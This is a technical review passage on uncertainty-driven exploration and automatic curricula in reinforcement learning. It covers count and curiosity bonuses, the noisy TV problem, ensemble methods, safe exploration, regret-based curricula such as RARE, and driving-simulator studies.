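Active learning chooses among examples that already exist, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has to reach a situation before it can learn from it, and getting there may take many steps. DeepSea, a standard test of exploration, shows how poorly random actions work for this. The agent drops one row per step through a square grid, moving left or right each time. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right at every step. In a grid with 50 rows, an agent that moves at random gets there about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. Each move to the right also carries a small penalty, so an agent that has not yet found the reward learns to go left.

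An intrinsic reward, or curiosity bonus, can give an agent a reason to visit an uncertain state before it knows what is there. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) gives the total reward at each step as r = e + βi, where e is the reward from the task, i is the bonus, and β sets how much the bonus counts. The agent learns its Q-values from this total, so it will cross familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one.

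### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. The bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after 100. The error in an average of n noisy outcomes shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus falls about as fast as the agent's epistemic uncertainty.

Counting does not work with camera images, because almost no image repeats exactly. Pseudo-counts solve this with a density model, which learns how probable each state is, given the states seen so far. Suppose the model gives a state probability ρ before training on it once more, and probability ρ′ afterwards. The pseudo-count is 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1). If the probability doubles, the pseudo-count is 1 and the bonus is 1. If it rises only from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is 10 and the bonus is 0.32. A new image that resembles many earlier ones therefore gets only a small bonus.

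### Optimism and Thompson sampling

An agent with an ensemble can explore without a change to its reward by optimistically picking the action with the highest Q_mean + λQ_std, where Q_mean and Q_std are the mean and standard deviation of the members' Q-values and λ sets the degree of optimism. Suppose "go" has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and "stop" has a known value of 6. With λ = 1, "go" scores 7, so the agent tries it. If further attempts leave the mean at 5 but reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, "go" scores 5.5 and the agent chooses "stop". In the earlier junction example, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.30 after one attempt and to 0.03 after 100.

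Thompson sampling explores without a bonus. The agent draws one member of the ensemble at random and follows that member's Q-values for a whole episode, as Hoel and colleagues' intersection agent did. If the members' values for "go" follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a randomly drawn member values "go" above 6 about 31% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, this happens about 2% of the time. The agent thus tries an action with roughly the probability that the action is best, given what it currently knows.

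Keeping the same member for the whole episode matters in DeepSea. An agent following a member that overestimates the value of the right-hand corner will move right fifty times in a row. If the agent drew a new member at every step, it might turn back before reaching the corner.

Optimism also works with an ensemble of world models, which are networks that predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. In *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020) trained several such models on a simulated robot's camera images. Each model predicts a sequence of future steps and estimates the total reward, and the exploring policy maximises the mean of these totals plus β times their standard deviation. A negative β would make the policy cautious. The robot eventually uses a separate policy trained with β = 0. On average, the method was more than 20% more sample-efficient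 than the methods they compared it with.

Seyde and colleagues measure uncertainty about reward because much of an agent's uncertainty is irrelevant to its task. A two-legged robot can fall in many ways, and predicting each fall exactly would not help it walk. Their trained models' predictions agreed closely for walking but much less for falling. This approach saves data, but the robot learns little about the states around an accident, which is a serious drawback for a developer who wants to find rare dangerous cases.

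### Curiosity about what happens next

Prediction-error curiosity rewards an agent for reaching states that it predicted badly. A network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the squared difference between the predicted and actual next states. Predicting every pixel would be wasteful, so the intrinsic curiosity module predicts a compressed description of the next state instead. Ali Taïga and colleagues included this module in their comparison. It learns the description by predicting which action led from one state to the next, so the description tends to leave out anything the agent's actions do not affect. In a predictable environment, the bonus falls towards zero as the network learns.

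Random network distillation (RND) also rewards prediction error, but its predictor learns to match the outputs of a fixed random network instead of forecasting the next state. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), who introduced the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tested whether the error reflects how rare an input is in the training data. They trained the predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

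Another option is to reward disagreement among several models of the environment. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that trains an ensemble to predict the next step. The bonus is the variance of the predictions:

i(s,a) = (1/K) Σ (f_k(s,a) − f̄(s,a))²

Here f_k is the prediction of model k, f̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of models. The agent also learns a world model and uses it to plan towards states where it expects the predictions to disagree. An agent with an ordinary novelty bonus finds out that a state has a high bonus only by visiting it, and by then the state is less novel. The researchers tested Plan2Explore on 20 control tasks with camera images. After exploring without any task reward, it could perform the tasks with little or no further practice.

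Curiosity can also help collect training data for other parts of a system. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a world model's curiosity signal guides a robot towards experiences that will improve its vision model.

### The noisy TV problem

A prediction-error bonus includes aleatoric uncertainty, which can trap the agent. For example, a maze might contain a television that shows a new random number every second, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The agent predicts the next number using the average of those it has seen. After n numbers, the squared error of this prediction is 1 + 1/n on average. The 1/n is epistemic, and the 1 is aleatoric and remains however many numbers the agent sees. If several models each learn from their own n numbers, the variance of their predictions is 1/n.

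| Bonus for watching the television | After 1 visit | After 100 visits | After 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√n | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Prediction error, 1 + 1/n | 2 | 1.01 | 1.0001 |
| Disagreement, 1/n | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

As the agent learns to predict the rest of the maze, its prediction-error bonus there approaches zero. The television still gives a bonus of 1 per visit, so the agent ends up watching it. In traffic, an agent could keep returning to the side road hidden behind a building for the same reason.

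Disagreement avoids the trap in principle because, with enough data, all the models predict the same average, even where the outcome is random. RND avoids it because its target is a fixed function of the state. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, random outcomes, a model that lacks the information or capacity to fit the target, and training that fails to find the best fit. RND removes the second and third causes, but poor training can still keep the error high in familiar states.

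None of this helps if the noise is part of the state. A screen of ten by ten black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so an agent that counts pictures will hardly ever see one twice, and its count bonus stays at 1. RND's error can stay high for the same reason. An agent that counts its positions in the maze does not have this problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) therefore tests RND with either the agent's position or the pixels as input, in a grid where half the cells emit random pixels.

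*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the effect in a set of rooms, one of which added a random number to the state. An agent with RND spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent that pursued a single goal. But its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent, so the noise mainly wasted time rather than preventing learning. The RND agent also visited 91% of possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, partly because each random number in the noisy room counted as a separate state. High coverage is therefore weak evidence of good exploration when the states contain noise.

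Noise also slows the decline of uncertainty measures that still approach zero in the long run. If the television's numbers had a variance of 100, the models' disagreement after n visits would be 100/n, and it would take 10,000 visits instead of 100 to fall to 0.01. An agent with a limited number of steps could use many of them at the television. As with any ensemble, disagreement also gives no bonus for a mistake that all the models share.

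*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards learning progress, the improvement in the agent's predictions. In the example, the television's prediction error falls from 2 to 1.01 over the first 100 visits and can fall by only another 0.01, so further visits earn little reward. Burda and colleagues knew of earlier methods of this kind but considered them to need too much computation to use at scale. Another solution is to learn how states relate to each other over time, as the agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) does. It visited every cell of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy region.

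### Evidence from Atari games

The best-known success of curiosity is in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to get past deadly obstacles and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Before RND, the best methods that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state found about half the rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. It was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even an agent that received only the bonus consistently found more than half the rooms. Most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of play at normal speed.

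Ali Taïga and colleagues tested how much of the progress on such games came from the bonuses. They added pseudo-counts, the intrinsic curiosity module and RND to the same learning agent and trained each version for 200 million frames. The baseline used ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a probability that, in this test, fell from 100% to 1% over the first million frames.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline did poorly, while agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points. Pseudo-counts, the oldest of the three bonuses, did just as well as the other two, reaching 5,000. In the other games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where the baseline was clearly better. In easier games, RND and the curiosity module only matched the baseline, and pseudo-counts did worse than the baseline in all but one. Ali Taïga and colleagues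 suggest that much of the earlier progress came from better learning agents.

A bonus can do harm because it changes what the agent tries to maximise. In an early example, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) used a prediction-error bonus that led to much faster learning than ε-greedy exploration across 14 Atari games but lowered the score in Q*bert. When the game changed abruptly, the predictor could not adapt, so almost every state earned the same bonus.

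The 2019 comparison is good evidence that a bonus tuned on one game may not help in another, but it doesn't disprove RND's earlier success. Ali Taïga and colleagues trained RND on about a tenth as many frames as Burda and colleagues had, and left out other techniques that Burda's team had found important. They also measured only scores, so an agent could have visited many more unusual states without any change in its score.

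### Using the bonus more carefully

An added bonus can mislead an agent whose estimate of the reward is itself unreliable. EUBRL, which Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, designed to address this, replaces the estimated reward with a weighted average:

r′ = (1 − P) r + P E

Here r is the estimated reward, E is the epistemic uncertainty, and P is E divided by its largest possible value. Suppose that value is 1, r is 0.2, and E is 1/√n after n visits. After one visit, P is 1, so the agent ignores the estimated reward and receives 1. It receives 0.35 after four visits and 0.19 after 100. If E were simply added to r, as with an ordinary bonus, the agent would receive 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The bonus part of EUBRL's reward falls as 1/n, faster than a count bonus that falls as 1/√n.

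Ma and Lee prove that, in environments with a finite number of states, the total reward EUBRL loses while learning is close to the lowest loss any method can guarantee. In Chain, a small task with five states, EUBRL earned 3,473 points on average over 500 runs. An agent with a 1/√n bonus earned 3,462, which is within one standard error of EUBRL's average. Both agents with bonuses outperformed Thompson sampling, which earned 3,158, and an agent that planned with the same kind of beliefs but no bonus, which earned 3,078.

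EUBRL's advantage was clearer in larger tasks. In a version of DeepSea with random rewards and movements, one EUBRL variant solved the task in every run at every size tested. Thompson sampling had trouble with larger grids even without the randomness. Ma and Lee suspect that Thompson sampling drew new beliefs too often and kept exploring when it had nearly found the solution.

Ma and Lee also prove that EUBRL can fail when its initial beliefs are confidently wrong. In their example, an agent choosing between two options starts out almost certain that the better one is worse. Its uncertainty about that option is low, so the bonus is too small to make the agent try it, and the mistake can last indefinitely. Likewise, a driving agent whose network assigns low uncertainty to closed lanes would have no reason to explore them.

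EUBRL keeps explicit beliefs about every state, which is impossible with camera images or a robot's joint positions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues built a method for neural networks, called DEVOTE. Its exploring policy maximises

Q(s,a) = b(s,a) + β [u(s,a) + F(s,a)]

where b is the estimated value of the task, u is the novelty of the current state and action, and F is the novelty that the agent expects to reach later. They measure u by how far the trained network still is from cancelling its random prior. This difference can be positive or negative, so differences of +2 and −2 at two steps of a route would cancel out. DEVOTE uses their absolute values, which add up to 4 (ignoring the discount).

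Another problem is that the novel states change as the agent explores, so its networks have to keep relearning where to go. In a U-shaped maze, more and more of the exploring policy's neurons became inactive, and the agent eventually stopped finding new areas. Diaz-Bone and colleagues prevented this by periodically mixing the weights of the exploration networks with new random values. They did not do this to the network that estimates the task's value, so the agent kept what it had learned about the task.

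The researchers compared DEVOTE with RND, Thompson sampling and a method based on a world model, with five runs in each of five environments. In three of the environments, the agents received no task reward, and the researchers counted how many different states they visited. DEVOTE was best in a spiral maze and with a simulated running robot, and it matched the best method in DeepSea. RND helped in DeepSea and with the running robot but failed in the maze. Thompson sampling did well in the maze but helped little elsewhere.

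The other two environments had a task reward that led the agent into a dead end. For example, a four-legged robot earned reward for moving towards a goal, but had to move away from it to get round a wall. DEVOTE earned the most reward in both environments. However, Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose its length scale separately for each environment, based on how well it explored there, which may have given it an advantage. They also tested it only with exact measurements of the state, not with camera images.

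### When mistakes end the episode

A novelty bonus can directly reward an agent for getting into danger. Burda and colleagues plotted the random network distillation (RND) bonus during one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, and many of its peaks came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. They also had the agent count the novelty it could find in later games, so that dying did not cut off its future bonuses. Otherwise, they argued, it would avoid risky manoeuvres that might lead to a new room. Agents trained on the bonus alone explored more rooms when future bonuses carried over between games.

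In a simulator, this behaviour could supply near misses to learn from, but on a real road it would be unacceptable. Even in a simulator, it can stop the agent from learning if every mistake ends the episode. For example, a walking robot that can take one step needs to repeat that step before it can learn the next. If it seeks novelty from the start, it will probably fall before it reaches the second step.

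In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026) use uncertainty to decide when to explore, not where to go. Their agent, ADEU, draws each action from a distribution centred on its policy's choice. The distribution widens as the agent becomes more uncertain about the current state, so it follows its policy in familiar states and experiments in unfamiliar ones.

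They tested ADEU on simulated robots, using the RND error as its measure of uncertainty. For comparison, they gave another agent the same error as an extra reward. The table shows the average reward per episode during training, across 15 runs.

| Robot | Constant random noise | RND error as extra reward | RND error controls the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 376 | 10 | 733 |
| Walker | 564 | 1 | 745 |
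| Ant | 345 | −2,658 | 1,072 |
| Humanoid | 86 | 85 | 313 |
| Humanoid standing up | 61,511 | 55,211 | 73,895 |

The same signal was harmful or useless as a reward but helpful for deciding when to explore. Two details weaken this result. The paper's formula adds the RND error to the task reward without an adjustable weight, and a smaller bonus might have done less harm. ADEU's formula also keeps the noise between 0.1 and 0.2, while the comparison agent always used 0.2, so some of ADEU's improvement may have come from using less noise everywhere. A test with constant noise of 0.1 could have checked this.

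Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis also counted safety violations in a grid of 1,500 by 1,500 cells, some of which the agent was supposed to avoid. An agent with a novelty bonus averaged 0.55 violations per episode, compared with 0.34 for ε-greedy exploration and 0.10 for an optimistic ensemble, which also learned far more of the task. ADEU averaged only 0.01, but its figure isn't comparable because the researchers had trained it beforehand to act safely next to the forbidden cells. The other three results support the concern that seeking novelty for its own sake leads to more violations, though they come from only five runs in an artificial grid.

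### One estimate for exploration and for warnings

An agent that uses an uncertainty estimate to explore a simulator can later use the same estimate to recognise unfamiliar situations. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested this on simulated distribution networks, which carry electricity from the main grid to homes and businesses. The agent controlled generators, batteries and transformers to keep costs down, and received a penalty if a voltage left its permitted range or a line was overloaded. The larger network had 907 connection points and required 286 control settings at every step.

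As in Hoel and colleagues' truck study, several neural networks predict the range of total future rewards for each action. The differences between their predictions give the epistemic estimate, and the spread within each prediction gives the aleatoric estimate, which reflects fluctuations in sunshine, demand and prices. Only the epistemic estimate counts towards the exploration bonus, so ordinary fluctuations should not attract the agent as a noisy television would.

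During training, the agent considers its policy's preferred action and a set of alternatives. It picks the one with the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus, which is α times the epistemic estimate. Zhang lowers α as training proceeds, so the bonus counts for less. But the training objective pushes the networks' predictions apart to stop them from becoming identical, which may keep the bonus higher in familiar states than the amount of data would justify.

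The agent finished training with a higher reward and fewer violations than six other learning methods. Those methods differed from it in several ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus. In a more direct test, the agent visited more distinct operating conditions with the bonus than with constant random noise, and a larger share of them were free of violations. This contrasts with the result for the novelty bonus in the grid, perhaps because Zhang's agent also weighs the predicted reward, which includes the penalties. But the test counted each condition only once, so it does not show how often the agent broke a limit while exploring.

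Zhang then tested the trained agent under unusual conditions, including faulty sensors, cyberattacks, surges in demand and weather data from another source. The epistemic estimate detected these conditions hardly better than much simpler methods did. With eleven networks, its AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.977 for a standard density estimate. When set to catch 95% of the unusual cases, both wrongly flagged about 6% of the normal ones.

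Zhang's estimate was much better than the four simpler methods at indicating which unusual conditions would cause trouble. Its rank correlation with the agent's loss of reward was 0.61, while theirs were between −0.22 and −0.16. Its correlation with the penalty for broken limits was 0.46, compared with 0.11 or less for the simpler methods. Zhang's estimate measures how uncertain the agent is about the consequences of its action, rather than how unfamiliar the state is, which is what the simpler methods measure.

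Zhang's agent seeks uncertain states during training, but in operation it hands control to a conventional program if the epistemic estimate for its chosen action is too high. The program calculates a safe setting from the network's equations. Zhang set the threshold using states in which the agent had performed badly. With a threshold that would catch 90% of those states, the agent handed over control in 75.8% of the test episodes, which removed 94.0% of the extra cost from broken limits. With a threshold that would catch 80%, it handed over control in 61.5% of episodes, which removed 88.0%.

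Much of this improvement could have come from handing over so many episodes, regardless of which ones were chosen. Handing over 75.8% of episodes at random would remove up to about 76% of the extra cost on average, so the uncertainty estimate contributed at least 18 percentage points, or at least 26 with the higher threshold. An operator who needed the conventional program this often might have little reason to use the learning agent, although the test conditions were deliberately unusual and handovers should be rarer on normal days. The study also took place entirely in simulation, where exploring an uncertain action could not damage equipment.

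A novelty bonus can also be turned into a penalty in tasks that involve no exploration. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each question, and a separate reward model scored them. With so many answers, the highest score often went to an unusual answer that the reward model had misjudged. They therefore trained a network to copy the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted the network's prediction error, times a weight λ, from each score. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy with 512 answers from 71.5% to 81.1%. Training the network to copy a random network instead, as RND does, gave at most 74.9%.

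## Choosing start states, goals and scenarios for training

An exploration bonus changes the reward an agent learns from. Developers can instead keep the reward unchanged and choose the state in which an episode begins, the goal the agent has to reach, or the traffic scenario the simulator loads. A rule for making this choice is called a curriculum.

In most automatic curricula, the training program stores situations, scores each one for how useful more practice on it would be, and picks higher-scoring situations more often. After the agent trains on a situation, the program updates that situation's score, because it may have become easy, and then picks again. Methods differ mainly in the score they use.

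### Restarting in uncertain states

*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) uses epistemic uncertainty to choose start states. The method needs a simulator that can save a state and return to it. Some episodes start in the usual way. For the rest, the method draws a batch of saved states and resets the simulator to the one the agent is most uncertain about. The agent then acts as usual, and the method adds the states the agent visits to the saved states.

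Starting an episode from a state the agent has already reached saves it from having to find its way back there. Random moves from the start of the 50-row DeepSea grid almost never reach the reward. If each episode instead begins at the furthest point the agent has reached on the route to the reward, random moves take it one row further on average before it turns the wrong way. About fifty restarts are then enough. Yin and colleagues found that many agents that earned nothing in DeepSea solved it easily with restarts. In Montezuma's Revenge, a fairly simple Q-network with restarts beat human scores.

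A rare event, such as a car running a red light once in 10,000 episodes, still takes 10,000 episodes on average to appear for the first time. After that, the developer can restart the simulator from just before the event any number of times. A restart lets the agent try braking earlier and see what happens, whereas replaying the stored transition only repeats the action it took the first time. But restarting cannot supply a situation that has never occurred in the simulator.

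### Setting goals in uncertain regions

A physical robot cannot jump back to a saved state, so it has to learn how to get there. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and a goal as input and picks actions to reach the goal. If the robot aims for one place and ends up in another, training can still use the run by treating it as a successful attempt to reach the second place.

In *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Guo and Brunskill (2019) used a goal-reaching policy to explore. The agent pursues the task in half of the episodes. In the other half, it picks a goal at random from the K stored states with the highest uncertainty estimates, tries to reach it within a time limit, takes one random action, and picks another goal. Guo and Brunskill argue that this method tolerates errors in the uncertainty estimate better than an exploration bonus does.

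Suppose an agent can explore two equally distant junctions, A and B, with uncertainty scores of 0.50 and 0.48. If the scores fall with experience, a few visits bring A below 0.48, and an agent with an uncertainty bonus moves on to B. But if random traffic keeps A's score at 0.50, that agent visits A every time and never reaches B. An agent that picks its goal at random from the two highest scores visits each junction about 50 times in 100 attempts.

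This protection is limited because the agent still spends half of its attempts at A, and if K junctions had such traffic, they would take up every goal. The risk applies to Guo and Brunskill's agent because its uncertainty score was the error in predicting the next state, which includes aleatoric uncertainty.

Guo and Brunskill tested the method on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and on a simulated robot arm that pushes a box to an unknown position. Agents that chose uncertain states as their goals learned fastest on both tasks. Agents with random goals came second in Mountain Car but explored less well than agents with a bonus when pushing the box, so the uncertainty estimate contributed to the result. But the two-junction argument cannot explain the result in Mountain Car, where K was 1, so the agent always chose the most uncertain state. They also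 argue that a bonus changes as the agent explores, so the Q-network has to keep relearning it, while the way to reach a given place stays the same. This argument fits the Mountain Car result better.

In *Query The Agent*, Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022) trained an agent that sets itself goals in regions where it is uncertain. They found that its goal selection can be very sensitive to errors in the uncertainty estimates. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05 to these estimates, performance fell and eventually collapsed.

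The sampling rule probably explains the difference. Alverio and colleagues rescale uncertainty from 0 to 1 and choose each goal with a probability proportional to 626 times its uncertainty minus 591, or zero if the result is negative. A goal with an uncertainty of 1.00 is therefore over nine times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.95, and the agent never chooses a goal below 0.944. If the added noise was on the same scale, its standard deviation of 0.05 was nearly as large as the whole range of eligible uncertainties, from 0.944 to 1.

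A gentler rule seems to need less precise estimates of uncertainty. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) choose each goal with probability proportional to the standard deviation of an ensemble's Q-values. In their mazes, three networks performed about as well as ten, and several other formulas for turning disagreement into a probability gave similar results.

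Zhang and colleagues aim for goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, in episodes of 50 steps. Three networks estimate the value of an easy goal as −5, −6 and −5, one it cannot reach as −49, −50 and −50, and one it sometimes reaches as −15, −30 and −45. The standard deviations are 0.47, 0.47 and 12.25. The agent picks each goal with probability proportional to its standard deviation, so it picks the third goal 93% of the time.

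They tested this on 18 simulated tasks, including mazes and a robot hand turning a block. On most of them, agents learned faster with this method than with uniformly random goals or several other curricula, although random goals were competitive on some. In Alverio and colleagues' mazes, however, the method soon fell behind and failed to solve many of the larger ones.

In Alverio and colleagues' agent, each of three Q-networks also predicts the next state from its internal features, and the agent uses the spread of those predictions as its measure of uncertainty. The agent did much worse when it used disagreement about Q-values instead. Alverio and colleagues suggest that Q-values are noisier because they combine errors about the reward, the next state and everything after it. They tested the agent only in two-dimensional mazes of their own design, so the result may not carry over to robot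 hands.

### Unknown, unlucky or impossible

Other curricula score situations by the agent's results. The simplest score is the failure rate, 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Another score is regret, the gap between the best possible performance and the agent's current performance. A third is learnability, p(1 − p), which multiplies the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from by its room for improvement.

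The table applies these scores to five situations.

| Situation | Best possible success rate | Agent's success rate, p | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half learned | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Possible but never solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pure luck | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only regret ranks all five sensibly, but it requires knowing the best possible result. The failure rate selects impossible situations as often as those the agent could learn. Learnability excludes impossible situations, but also possible ones that the agent has never solved. It also gives little weight to rare accidents. A scenario that the agent survives 99% of the time has a learnability of 0.0099, about 4% of the maximum. Learnability also keeps selecting situations that depend on luck, just as a prediction-error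 bonus keeps drawing an agent to a noisy television.

Temporal-difference error is the correction in each Q-value update, such as the 1.7 in the truck example at the start. A common score, positive value loss, averages these errors but counts negative ones as zero, so only better-than-expected results raise it. If an agent succeeds with probability p in a one-step task with a reward of 1 for success, and correctly expects a reward of p, its error is 1 − p in a fraction p of its attempts, so the average is again p(1 − p). This score doesn't need a known best result, but it has the same weaknesses as learnability and is also affected by any errors in the agent's value estimates.

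Epistemic uncertainty doesn't need a known best result either, and it should fall with experience even in situations that depend on luck. But it starts high for anything untried, possible or not. An ensemble's disagreement about an impossible goal falls after enough failed attempts, but it can also fall for a possible goal that the agent keeps missing, because the networks all learn to predict a low value. A measure of the goal's own novelty would stay high for a sealed room the agent can never enter. The goal-setting agents of Guo and Brunskill and of Alverio and colleagues avoid such goals by choosing only states they have already visited.

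When the best possible return is unknown, many methods substitute the best return the agent has achieved so far, as *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes. This substitute brings back both mistakes. If the agent has never solved a solvable situation, its best return there is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0. If success depends on luck and the agent averages 0.5, a single lucky attempt raises its best return to 1, so the estimated regret is 0.5 even if no policy could do better.

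*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such estimates work on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly from those an agent always failed to those it always solved. Regret estimated from the best return had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability but often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect this happened because the robot sees only part of its surroundings, which makes its value estimates poor.

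Their alternative regularly runs the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels. This method beat random selection and the regret-based methods in four environments. True regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it, so the problem with the regret-based methods is how they estimate regret. To evaluate each agent, the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage on which it did worst, and ran it on those again to measure its success rate. This suits safety questions better than an average over all levels does.

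*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of these findings. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a new regret estimate that identifies challenging levels better than earlier ones.

### RARE

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) combines restarts with regret in a method called RARE. During training, RARE archives states that have a large temporal-difference error or are novel according to random network distillation (RND). It uses novelty only to admit states to the archive. Every 10,000 episodes, RARE trims the archive to a varied selection, runs the current policy many times from each remaining state, and ranks the states by estimated regret. One version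 starts more episodes in high-regret states, and the other replays transitions from those episodes more often.

Suppose an agent on a racetrack succeeds 55% of the time from a narrow alley where the best possible rate is 60%, and 75% of the time from a wide bend where the best is 95%. A curriculum based on failure would concentrate on the alley, where the agent fails 45% of the time, compared with 25% on the bend. RARE would concentrate on the bend, because regret, the gap between the agent's success rate and the best possible rate, is 20 percentage points there and only 5 in the alley.

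The best possible rates are unknown, so RARE uses the best result from earlier evaluations of similar states. Each result averages many runs, so one lucky run has little effect. If no similar state has been evaluated, RARE treats perfect performance as possible, which directs practice towards new states. But if the agent still fails every time at the next evaluation, the best earlier result is 0 and so is the estimated regret, which means a hard but possible state gets the same estimate as an impossible one. RARE adds a constant to every score so that such states still get some practice.

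Gros and colleagues tested RARE on Racetrack, where a car has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall and its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail. They measured safety as the probability of reaching the goal. On one map, this was 0.74 for RARE, 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts in rarely visited states, and 0.50 for a standard Q-network. RARE also did better on two of the three main test maps and about equally well on the third. In a grid world with moving obstacles, the standard Q-network never found the goal, and neither did a version that replays experiences with large errors more often. Go-Explore found the goal but reached it less reliably than RARE.

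The researchers replaced regret with the failure rate on one map. The agent then over-practised an alley where it could improve little, and it performed worse overall. This is direct evidence for using regret rather than the failure rate, though the map was built to show the difference.

RARE's evaluations may also take a lot of computation. During training, RARE estimates each state's success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, which by a standard statistical bound takes up to about 740 runs per state. One of the maps had 151 archived states, so a single evaluation there could take over 110,000 runs, more than the 100,000 episodes of training.

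Scherer's bachelor's thesis, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025), applied the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The method often made the robots more likely to survive an episode or made results more consistent, but the benefit depended on the robot, the task and the reward.

### Curricula for driving

Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, trained a camera-based agent to cross intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Their curriculum stores up to 1,000 scenarios and picks among them mainly by positive value loss. It also gives some weight to how long ago the agent last practised each one, because old scores become unreliable. They compared this curriculum with training on a fixed set of scenarios and on random scenarios. The table shows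 how often each agent crashed at intersections it had not seen in training. A density of 1.0 means the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles.

| Traffic density | Fixed scenarios | Random scenarios | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 45% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 83% | 65% | 44% |

The agent trained with the curriculum also drove slightly faster than the one trained on random scenarios, so it did not avoid crashes by driving slowly. Some of its advantage probably came from learning faster. At a density of 0.75, it crossed successfully 58% of the time after a million updates, compared with 25% for the other agent, but after two million the gap had narrowed to 68% against 55%. The curriculum also makes small random changes to its stored scenarios, and the study did not test how much this contributed. It also did not report how much the crash rates vary between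 training runs. Even the best agent crashed in 44% of the busiest scenarios, which is far too often for driving on real roads.

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz et al., 2026) tests a much larger system, CL4AD. It uses GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of scenarios in parallel, with traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. A single policy controls all the vehicles. The paper compares choosing scenarios uniformly at random with choosing them by each of seven scores: three estimates of regret, two kinds of learnability, and two measures of how far the agent strays from the recorded human driving.

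CL4AD ranks the scenarios by score and picks each with a probability proportional to its rank raised to the power −1/β. The top scenario is 100 times as likely to be picked as the hundredth when β = 1, but only about three times as likely when β = 4. Values of 2 to 4 worked better than the lower ones common in earlier work, because the policy changes so much between updates that scores quickly go out of date.

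With 1,000 training scenarios, CL4AD reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenarios a billion steps earlier than random selection and reduced training time by 77%. With 80,000 scenarios, it improved sample efficiency by 72%, but favouring crowded scenarios worked equally well. Koprulu and colleagues also report a 67% improvement in sample efficiency on a smaller graphics card, with 100 parallel scenarios instead of 800. If that means 67% fewer steps, CL4AD needed about a third as many steps as random selection to reach 99%.

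These figures measure how quickly vehicles learn to reach their goals, not how safely they drive. An episode continues after a collision or after a vehicle leaves the road, so a vehicle that crashes can still count as a success. The goals in the test scenarios were also only about one second's drive away, which leaves little time for anything to go wrong.

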